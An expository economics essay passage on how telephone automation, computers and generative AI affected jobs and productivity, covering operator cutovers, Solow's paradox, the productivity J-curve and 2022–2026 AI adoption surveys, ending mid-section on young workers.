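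A 1933 government survey, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

### The young women who came later

Cutovers also closed off a common first job. Feigenbaum and Gross report that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The true fall may be closer to 50 percent, or smaller, because a related estimate in their AT&T study, for women aged 16 to 25, works out at about 41 percent.

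This loss did not show up in national totals for years. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of Bell telephones already had dial service. The number fell to 153,000 in 1940. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 dropped from 69 to 28 percent. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls, needed more experience, and companies hired fewer beginners. Economists now look for a similar pattern among early-career workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

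Young women who reached working age after a cutover seem to have found other jobs. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job barely changed. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the data cannot quite rule out that other employers replaced none of the lost jobs.

The changes in occupation make that possibility less likely. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work and typing rose by 0.5. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into both kinds of work, but those aged 16 to 20 went mainly into restaurants, which paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages, although they could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

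They think employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone companies no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They found no such pattern for restaurant work. Cheaper telephone service cannot explain the new jobs, since prices tended to rise after a cutover. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

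These women had advantages that other displaced workers may lack. Office work was expanding across the country, and employers were willing to hire young white women for it. But in the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after cutovers.

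## Computers and the delayed rise in productivity, 1971 to 2005

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for more than thirty years by then, and the microprocessor, which put a computer's processing circuits on a single chip, had been on sale since 1971. American productivity growth picked up in about 1995. The lag is 24 years if measured from the microprocessor and 14 years if measured from the IBM personal computer of 1981. As with factory electrification, economists disagree about how much of the lag came from the time firms needed to reorganise. They have better evidence for computers because researchers could survey firms during the change.

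### The figures behind Solow's remark

From 1948 to 1973, American output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1.9 percent. After 1973 the rates fell to 1.1 and 0.2 percent (Triplett 1998, *The Solow Productivity Paradox*). Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the earlier rate and about 63 years at the later one.

Productivity growth slowed further after Solow wrote. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that total factor productivity grew by only 0.11 percent a year between 1988 and 1996. Computers' share of the services that businesses got from all their equipment had risen from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 13.8 percent in 1990.

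There are two puzzles: why productivity growth fell after 1973, and why computers did not restore it. The economist Zvi Griliches insisted on the distinction and called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem". The slowdown began only two years after the first microprocessor, when businesses owned very few computers. Computers could have been raising productivity growth all along while something else reduced it by more.

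### Small shares and badly measured output

One explanation for the delay was that there were too few computers to affect growth much. In growth accounting, equipment's contribution to output growth is its share of income times the growth rate of its stock. If computers earn 0.6 percent of all income and their stock grows by 27 percent a year, they add only 0.16 percentage points to annual growth. *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) estimated the same contribution for 1970 to 1992. Computers went out of date so quickly that even in 1993 they made up only 2 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings. Including software and the staff who ran the computers roughly doubled the contribution, but it was still small. Assuming that computers earned far more than other equipment did not change the conclusion.

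The economic historian Nicholas Crafts thought people had expected too much of computers. Econlib (2007) quotes his calculation that information and communications technology had added more to American growth over 25 years than steam had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity.

Computers' small share of the capital stock explains well why they did not raise output faster. It is a weaker explanation for slow TFP growth, which is probably what Solow meant. Computers raise TFP only if firms get more out of them than the accounts credit to them, and we cannot determine from that share whether firms did.

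Griliches suggested in 1994 that businesses had put most of their computers in industries whose output was hard to measure. More than 70 percent of private computer investment had gone into trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. Triplett gives the cash machine as an example. A transaction at a machine cost a bank about half as much as one with a teller, but customers made smaller transactions about twice as often, so banks saved little. Customers gained convenience, which did not count as output because banks usually did not charge for it.

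Restructuring could also shift the gains to work that was hard to measure. Triplett describes an American toy company that used computers and cheap telecommunications to contract out its manufacturing to Asia, ship straight to retailers and handle its billing offshore. The company became much more profitable, but only its head office remained in the United States, and statisticians had no good measure of a head office's output.

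Poor measurement can hide gains from computers, but it cannot explain why productivity growth fell after 1973 unless measurement also got worse. Badly measured industries did become a larger part of the economy, but David reports that this shift lowered measured growth in output per hour by only 0.13 percentage points, less than 12 percent of the slowdown. The slowdown was also abrupt, whereas the mix of industries changed gradually.

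Triplett and David disagreed about whether new products had made the problem worse. Triplett pointed out that the number of products in an average grocery store quadrupled between 1948 and 1972 but only doubled between 1972 and 1994, so choice had been growing faster before the computer age. David replied that the total misses products that replace others. He estimated that, if shops stocked half of the new products on offer, new products rose from about 9 percent of a supermarket's range in 1975 to 46 percent in 1992. Statisticians usually add a new product to their price indexes only after its price has fallen steeply, so the indexes miss that fall. David's point seems right, but it shows only that the error could have grown, and he did not estimate by how much.

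### Private gains, waste and slow reorganisation

A computer can also make money for its owner without adding to what the economy produces. If two trading firms each spend $1 million on faster computers to beat the other, they may end up sharing the same profits as before. Triplett cites a stock market study by Bresnahan, Milgrom and Paul, who concluded that better information mostly affected who received the gains. He does not estimate how much business computing was of this kind.

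Some of the spending was wasted. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1998 that companies had abandoned 42 percent of their information-technology projects. David adds that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times the purchase price. In the 1980s these general-purpose computers replaced machines that did only one job, such as word processing, and cost less to run. The new computers were more flexible, but employees had to learn new software every few years and solve problems that the old machines had never caused.

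David's own explanation was that firms needed time to reorganise, as they had with electricity. Many companies added personal computers to their mainframes (large central computers) but used the new machines mainly as terminals, much as factory owners had added motors while keeping their shafts. He also argued that economists were wrong to treat delay, waste and mismeasurement as competing explanations, because a big reorganisation would be expected to produce all three. Some firms spend money on changes that fail, and statisticians are slow to count the new goods that result. This is sensible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because almost any disappointing figure fits it. A better test is whether firms that reorganised did better with the same computers than firms that did not.

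### The surge of 1995 to 2004

In 1994 Oliner and Sichel thought that rapidly rising purchases of computers and software would probably not raise economic growth much. Within two years productivity was growing faster. When they repeated their calculations in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they found that growth in output per hour had risen by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed about two thirds of that rise to information technology.

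Computers raised growth in two ways. The industries that made computers and chips became much more productive, which raised TFP directly. Other industries bought far more equipment as prices fell, and giving each worker more equipment raised output per hour.

Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh estimated in 2008 that output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, 2.7 percent from 1995 to 2000 and 2.5 percent from 2000 to 2006. They attributed 59 percent of the growth in the late 1990s to information technology, but only 38 percent after 2000. Much of the later growth came from total factor productivity (TFP) outside the industries that made the technology. This would fit delayed gains from reorganisation, although TFP is the growth that measured inputs don't explain, and it could have risen for other reasons.

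Stiroh also looked at which industries sped up. In 1998 work cited by Triplett, he found that TFP growth fell in industries as they used more computers. By 2002 he had data for the surge, and found that nearly all of the rise in growth of output per hour came from industries that either made information technology or used it intensively. Other industries contributed nothing on balance. We would expect a general boom alone to have spread the surge more evenly.

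Robert Gordon, the best-known sceptic, argued in *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000) that part of the acceleration in productivity was an ordinary boom and that almost all the rest was in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. He found that trend TFP growth had slowed in the remaining 88 percent of the private economy, despite enormous investment in computers.

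Gordon and Stiroh could both have been right about the 1990s. A bank that buys twice as many computers may raise its output per hour, which Stiroh measured, without raising its TFP, which Gordon measured. But Gordon's view that much of the surge was a passing boom became harder to defend after 2000, because output per hour kept growing quickly for several more years even though the stock market crashed and investment in technology fell.

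The surge then faded. Measured growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.63 percent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 0.40 percent a year between 2005 and 2017, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018). They calculate that if growth had continued at the earlier rate, American output at the end of 2017 would have been $3.46 trillion a year, or about 17 percent, higher.

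The slowdown began several years before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis did not start it. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the slowdown was largest in industries that made information technology or used it intensively, the same kinds of industry that had led the surge. The most likely explanation is that many of the gains were one-off improvements. For example, a retailer that connects its tills to its warehouses can eliminate unnecessary stock only once. Even at its height, the surge had only brought TFP growth back to near its rate before 1973.

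### What firms had to change

National figures cannot show whether reorganisation caused the delay, so Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied individual companies. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), they followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 to test whether firms that increased their computer use faster than others also increased their output faster, after allowing for other capital and labour.

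Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Growth accounting assumes this, and it implies that computers had no effect on total factor productivity (TFP). Over five to seven years, computers added up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were also making other investments during those years, such as training staff and redesigning procedures, and that the long-run figure included the returns on these as well.

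Other evidence supports this reading. David reports that the unusually high returns on computers largely disappeared once researchers accounted for workers' education, training and company reorganisation. In a study of French manufacturers, accounting for the quality of the workforce alone removed the high returns. Computers also lost value so quickly that part of the high return was needed to break even.

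Other factors could produce a similar result. Errors in a firm's computer records matter more over one year than over seven, so they would make the short-run effect look too small. The sample also contained only large firms, and some of their gains may have come at the expense of smaller rivals. I expect these problems explain some of the fivefold difference, but the pattern is what slow reorganisation would produce.

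In a 2002 paper, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked more directly at how firms organised work. They surveyed several hundred large American firms in the mid-1990s, asking whether employees worked in self-managing teams and whether workers or managers decided the pace and method of work. They combined the answers with data on computers, skills and output. Firms with more computers tended to have more decentralised work and more educated staff, and computers raised output more in firms that also had the other two.

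In a 1998 summary of this research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers but kept their old ways of working could do worse than firms that had changed nothing. AT&T faced a similar problem, because automating only the switchboard would have left switching mismatched with the rest of its operations.

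The main weakness is that the survey recorded each firm's organisation only once, so it could not show whether a firm became more productive after it decentralised. Well-managed firms may simply have been better at choosing both computers and working practices.

### One bank, two departments

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, examines how one large bank handled cheques. In the 1990s the bank began to photograph cheques digitally, so employees could work from an image on a screen instead of passing the paper around. Two departments used the same technology but ended up with very different jobs.

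Downstairs, in deposit processing, clerks used to read the amount on each cheque and type it in. After the bank introduced software that could read many of the amounts, the remaining clerks typed only those it could not read. The bank needed fewer people with a high-school education for this work, and the jobs that were left became narrower.

Upstairs, employees dealt with exceptions, such as overdrawn accounts and requests to stop a payment. Different clerks had handled different kinds of exceptions, so a customer with two problems might have to deal with two people. With the images on screen, managers could give one clerk all the exceptions for a group of accounts. These jobs became broader, and the bank wanted people with better problem-solving skills for them.

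The change in the downstairs department was close to a tool-level change, since the computer took over one task and the flow of work stayed much the same. Upstairs, managers redesigned the work. The computer's capabilities alone would not have been enough to predict the jobs in either department. The comparison covers only one bank, but it holds the employer and the technology constant, which the surveys of firms could not do.

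### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also distort productivity figures. Much of its cost is staff time, which employees spend redesigning procedures and training colleagues instead of making something to sell. National accounts include the wages for this work but leave out most of what it creates, which economists call intangible capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked out how this affects measured TFP.

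The simplest case is an economy in which hours worked and measured capital stay the same. Let Y be measured output, U the year's unmeasured investment and R the earnings from past unmeasured investment, and write Δ for the change from one year to the next. Statisticians see only Y, so

measured TFP growth = ΔY / Y

A full account would add the unmeasured investment to output. It would also subtract the contribution of the hidden capital, as it does for any other input. Dividing by Y throughout, for simplicity, gives

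true TFP growth = (ΔY + ΔU − ΔR) / Y

The error is the difference between the two:

measured − true = (ΔR − ΔU) / Y

Measured productivity growth is too low while firms are rapidly increasing their hidden investment, because the statistics leave out that investment and it has produced few earnings yet. Measured growth is too high later, when the investment declines and the earnings arrive.

In a simple example, an economy produces 100 a year and takes three years to reorganise. Each unit it spends on reorganising adds one unit of hidden capital, which never wears out and earns 25 percent a year, starting the year after the spending. Technology does not improve, so true TFP growth is zero throughout.

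| Year | Hidden capital at start | Total output | Spent on reorganising | Measured output | Measured TFP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 4 | 96 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 101 | 8 | 93 | −3.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 103 | 4 | 99 | +6.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 104 | 0 | 104 | +5.1 |

In year 3, for example, earnings rise by 2 and spending falls by 4, so measured growth is 6/93, or 6.5 percent. Measured TFP drops by 7 percent and then climbs to 4 percent above its starting level, which gives the curve its J shape. That 4 percent gain is the return on 16 units of unrecorded investment.

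In a real economy labour and measured capital also grow. For each kind of asset, the formula then becomes

true − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment in the asset − growth of all capital)

Here s is investment in the asset as a share of output, and m is the amount that a dollar of the asset adds to a firm's stock market value. m is Tobin's q, the ratio that Olmstead and Rhode adapted for horses. If m is 10, Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the extra $9 as hidden investment that went with the purchase, including the costs of adjusting to it. With m at 10, s at 2 percent and investment growing 5 percentage points a year faster than capital, measured TFP growth is too low by 9 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.9 percentage points a year.

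Hidden investment can be large without distorting measured growth. Each dollar of research and development added about $2 to $3 to a firm's value, but firms had increased this spending steadily for decades, so the output and input left out of the statistics nearly cancelled out. The error in measured growth was much larger for software, where investment had grown much faster than other investment.

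The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson 2021) estimates that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure once hidden investment in computers and software is counted. Most of the difference comes from software. A later presentation with the same title (Syverson 2022) puts the effect of software alone at 12.4 percent in 2016.

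The J-curve theory explains how productivity figures can mislead, but its estimates do little to explain Solow's paradox. They do not support treating the 1970s and 1980s as the dip and the surge after 1995 as the recovery. In the 2018 version, the measurement error became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow had made his remark. The error also made the surge look too small, because firms were investing so heavily in software at the time. Nor does hidden investment explain why the surge ended, since adjusted TFP growth slowed by even more than unadjusted growth.

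The size of the adjustment is also uncertain. The value of m for computers comes from an earlier study, which found that each $1 of computers was associated with about $12 of market value, with a margin of error from roughly $4 to $20. Share prices can be wrong, as they were in the late 1990s, and successful firms may buy more computers because they are successful.

Elsie Peng, a Goldman Sachs economist, estimated a much lower figure of at least $1.70 of intangible investment for each dollar of hardware (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The two figures do not cover quite the same things, but replacing $9 of hidden investment with $1.70 would shrink the adjustment by about four fifths.

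Peng's study supports the shape of the curve better than its size. Comparing industries, she found that computing slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. The industries that gained most were those that had invested most in redesigning work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. Firms did not increase their spending on redesigning work much until the mid-1990s. But Peng also found that chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, and that the internet was of limited use until enough people had joined it. Some firms that appeared slow to reorganise may have been waiting for technology that justified the change.

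### Whether computers resemble electricity

Triplett thought that David's comparison of computers with electricity was a poor guide because prices had changed so differently for the two technologies. The price of computing power fell by about 15 percent a year for about 45 years, to a two-thousandth of its original level. Electricity prices did not begin to fall until the fourth decade.

Triplett argued that price affected the order in which people found uses for each technology. Electricity was at first too expensive to replace a working water wheel, so people used it mainly for new purposes, such as powering factories away from rivers. Computers soon became cheap enough to replace mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters almost everywhere. People computerise their most valuable tasks first, so later uses tend to be worth less. If he was right, there was no reason to expect a large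 payoff from computers after a long delay.

His account of electricity does not fit factories very well, since many owners first used motors to turn the shafts they already had. His argument about later uses is also incomplete, because a company's thousandth computer may add little for calculation but be very useful if it lets the company connect every employee and change how they work.

David replied that Triplett had used the wrong price, because businesses wanted the services of a computer and its software together. Daniel Sichel had estimated that the price of these services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993. The price of electricity fell by 7.0 percent a year between 1899 and 1948. David argued that office work sped up much less than chips did, because each new generation of software used up much of the extra power. A fall of 7.9 percent a year for 45 years would make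 something about 40 times cheaper, not 2,000 times.

David also compared how fast electric motors and computers had spread. The capacity of secondary motors, his proxy for unit drive, grew by 26.2 percent a year relative to all factory power between 1899 and 1914. Computers' share of equipment services grew by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997. The match is weakened by the lack of a computer figure for 1997, which David estimated by extending the 1990–1992 trend. The computer series also includes improvements in quality, while the motor series measures only horsepower. David warned that such close matches were more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common cause.

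Triplett was right that price affected how long firms kept old equipment. Factory owners kept steam engines for decades because they still worked, but few offices kept mechanical calculators for long, so old equipment delayed computers much less. David replied that buying the machine was only part of the change, and that the pace depended on how easily firms could adapt everything connected to it. Evidence from firms favours him on this point. Computers became cheaper for every company at about the same time, but companies that had reorganised their work gained more from them.

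## Generative AI in firms and labour markets, 2022 to 2026

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to the general public. Four years later about a quarter of American firms use AI, and most executives report no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. Yet Anthropic reports that its Claude models write nearly all of the company's code. Farm machinery, electricity and computing had each restructured little of the economy four years after going on sale, so AI's small average effect to date is weak evidence about its eventual size.

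The capability date depends on the task, as it did with the tractor. The chatbots of 2022 could draft a letter or a short piece of code. By December 2026 the best models work as agents, which use software tools to carry out a job over many steps, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher.

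Models are less dependable on simple work than their single-try scores suggest. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. The lower figure matters more to an employer who wants to hand over a task completely.

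### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share of employers using AI in some part of the business rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026.

Those two figures come from the same survey question, but comparisons over longer periods often mix two versions of it. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", so a manufacturer whose accountants used a chatbot could now answer yes. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, finds that about 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in September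 2025 and about 30 percent in February 2026. The new wording probably caused much of that increase, but it does not explain the later rise to about 40 percent by October.

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order required it to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first two surveys with the new name, 24.2 and 25.0 percent of employers said yes, so the change does not seem to have affected many answers.

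Other measures of adoption give very different results. The figures in the table come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

| Measure | Period | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any function (Census) | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18 |
| Workers employed by such firms (Census) | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32 |
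| Workers in firms whose executives report using AI | Nov 2025 | 78 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41 |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | Nov 2025 | 12 |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for AI | Sept 2026 | 56 |

Part of the difference arises because some surveys count firms and others count workers. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees are less than 1 percent of all firms, but they employ 56 percent of workers and use AI the most. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 5 employees each and one with 500. If the large firm and 18 of the small ones use AI, 19 percent of firms have adopted it, but 59 percent of workers work at a firm that has. If half of those workers use AI themselves, about 30 percent of all workers use it.

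Allen thinks such differences explain much of the gap between the 18 percent in the Census survey and the 78 percent in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. But Bonney and colleagues got only 32 percent when they weighted the Census answers by employment, which casts doubt on this explanation because it closes just 14 of the 60 points. The rest must have other causes. Executives may count lighter use or feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI, and about a tenth of Census respondents don't know whether their firm does.

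Employers may also undercount their staff's use of AI. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI at work, but only 32 percent worked for firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI of any kind. Unless one of the surveys is badly wrong, some employees must be using it without their employer knowing or counting it.

Ramp's figure is high for a different reason. It counts payments by businesses that chose Ramp's services, which are probably more interested in new software than most. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of all businesses, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the series as covering all of them. Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of firms and the workers' survey for the share of workers, which seems right.

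### How much they use it

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run the survey of workers in the table every quarter since August 2024, and describe it in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). Poleg reports that by the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from about three in ten in late 2024.

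Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* separates occasional from daily use. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, gives the figures for a year earlier.

| Employees who use AI at work | Aug 2025 (%) | Aug 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45 | 53 |
| At least a few times a week | 23 | 32 |
| Daily | 10 | 16 |

Daily use of AI grew faster than occasional use, but fewer than a third of users use it every day. Half of employees use AI, but that figure is quite uninformative about how much they use it, because it counts someone who tried a chatbot twice last year the same as a programmer who uses one all day. Tractor ownership had the same weakness as a measure of farm power.

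AI has also spread widely but thinly across different kinds of work. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. In more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half in less than 3 percent of tasks. Similarly, Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

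Generative AI saves workers little time on average, and the savings vary widely. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8 percent less time working because of it. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent. About half of users saved almost nothing, a small group saved more than 20 percent, and a few took longer than before.

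Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found the same pattern in a survey of about 20,000 American workers. The 9 percent who said that AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved. Three quarters of workers in information and technology reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with a fifth in hospitality and service jobs. The survey recruited people online and not at random, and workers' own estimates of saved time are rough, but two separate surveys with such lopsided results are fairly convincing. A few workers have probably changed how they do their jobs, while most have added AI to their existing routines.

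Saving time does not automatically raise output. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports an estimate from the workers' survey team that generative AI saved 1.6 percent of all American working hours in early 2025, enough to have raised labour productivity by 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, or roughly half a percentage point a year. The calculation assumes that workers fill the saved time with equally useful work. If someone finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour on something trivial, their day is easier but the firm's measured output does not rise.

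### What executives and employees report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected the executives' firms over the previous three years and what the executives expected over the next three.

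Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI. But more than 90 percent of the executives reported no effect on employment at their firm, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

The executives expected larger effects soon. On average, they predicted that over three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent, so about half of the productivity gain would come from having fewer workers. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent. American employees, asked the same questions, thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The executives' forecast is more interesting because they decide how many people to hire, but they have no special knowledge of what AI models will be able to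 do in 2028.

McKinsey, a consultancy, asked a less demanding question and got a more favourable answer. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 37 percent reported that AI had had any effect on its operating profit, a share that had stayed flat. According to Benaich, the sample was 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

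Employees are more enthusiastic than executives. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65 percent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI thought it had improved their productivity and efficiency, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. These results can be consistent with the executives' answers. An employee notices when an email takes five minutes instead of ten, but a few saved minutes will not much change sales per employee, which is what an executive looks at. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort, which is roughly what we would expect from a tool-level change.

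In *The AI Moment?* (2026), Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, described several financial firms that use AI to process loan applications, from the first look at the documents to the final check. This saves time and money, but the applications still pass through the same steps. She compared it to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged. She also allowed for the less hopeful possibility that generative AI is useful but is not the invention that prompts firms to reorganise.

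### Why saved time doesn't reach the accounts

Experiments on single tasks have often found larger effects than any of the surveys. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14 percent, with the largest gains for beginners. He also cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took about 19 percent longer with AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so its result is a poor guide to programming in 2026.

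Frey's explanation for the difference should last longer. AI output can be wrong in ways that look plausible, so whenever someone is accountable for the result, a person has to check it:

net time saved = time saved in producing the work − time spent checking it

A lawyer who takes five hours to write a motion saves about three hours if AI drafts it in minutes and she checks it in two hours. If she has to look up every citation and reconstruct the argument, she may save nothing. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing in which opposing counsel had found invented citations. Checking is a bottleneck here, much as picking was for cotton, but more reliable models need less checking. For some work, such as code with good tests or formal proofs, a machine can also do much of the checking.

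Firms also have to give a model the information it needs. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) examined how businesses used Claude through its programming interface, which lets a company build the model into its own software. Businesses handed over a task, rather than working through it with the model, in 77 percent of these uses, compared with about half of chatbot conversations. But complex uses needed a lot of background material, and Appel and colleagues suggest that some firms will first have to modernise their data and write down what their employees know. This familiar kind of complementary investment is expensive, and almost none of it is recorded as spending on AI.

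Management also matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, links differences in AI use between the United States and Europe to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage employees to use AI. Differences in workers and firms also account for an important share. Lazer and colleagues found that 83 percent of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of those without it. Part of this difference may arise because firms train the people who stand to gain most.

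### Evidence for a J-curve

If firms are making unrecorded investments in AI, adopters should do worse at first and better later. The most direct test is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), in which Kristina McElheran and three colleagues used Census data on tens of thousands of American manufacturers to compare those that adopted AI with those that did not between 2017 and 2021.

Adopting AI reduced productivity by about 1.3 percentage points in the short run. An attempt to correct for firms choosing whether to adopt put the loss at around 60 points. That is hard to believe for a typical factory, and may apply only to an unusual group of firms whose adoption depended on the factor used for the correction. The finding that productivity fell is more reliable than the estimates of how much. Older firms lost the most, partly because they gave up management practices that had worked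 well, such as monitoring production targets. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than their rivals.

This fits the J-curve, but the early adopters that survived long enough to be measured may have been better firms from the start. The AI they used was also mostly pre-ChatGPT industrial software, such as machine vision and prediction, which a factory has to connect to its equipment. An office worker can use a chatbot without connecting it to anything, so generative AI may cause a smaller loss at first, and perhaps less reorganisation.

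The same unrecorded investment could be holding down national productivity figures. Suppose that American firms spend 1 percent of output on AI equipment and software, and that this spending grows 30 percentage points a year faster than their capital as a whole. Elsie Peng estimated that each dollar of computer hardware came with $1.70 of unrecorded investment. If the same ratio holds for AI, measured TFP growth is too low by 1.7 × 0.01 × 30, or about 0.5 percentage points a year. Nobody knows the right inputs for AI, and technology companies' spending on data centres may require much less reorganisation per dollar than a bank's spending on new software. But the error could plausibly be as large as the gain economists are looking for.

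### National productivity

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to the official figures that Frey cites. A San Francisco Fed measure, which removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively during a boom, shows labour productivity growing by only 0.2 percent over the year.

Frey treats the lower figure as cleaner, and on the whole it is, but the two are not directly comparable. The 1.8 percent figure is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, while the other is growth over a full year. A single quarter is so noisy that 1.8 percent would not be evidence of an effect from AI even without any adjustment. The adjustment relies on estimates of how hard firms are using their workers and equipment, and it could be inaccurate if AI lets people do the same work with less effort.

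Daly reported in February 2026 that most studies of the whole economy had found little sign of an effect from AI. This is unsurprising if AI has added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which can vary by more than that for reasons unrelated to technology. An effect the size of the computer surge, which added about a percentage point to growth in output per hour, should be visible within a few years, but none was visible at the end of 2025.

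### Small average effects on jobs in Denmark

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an early study of AI and jobs, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots ought to be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They also compared workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots with those that did not.

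The study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, close to the 3.8 percent in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*.

The design is much better than comparing exposed occupations with others, because it identifies who used the technology. Its main limit is that the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when models could help with parts of a job but could rarely carry out a long task alone. An average over all workers can also hide losses for a small group, and someone who never got hired has no earlier pay to compare.

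### The youngest workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for job losses in that group using monthly payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then followed employment by age.

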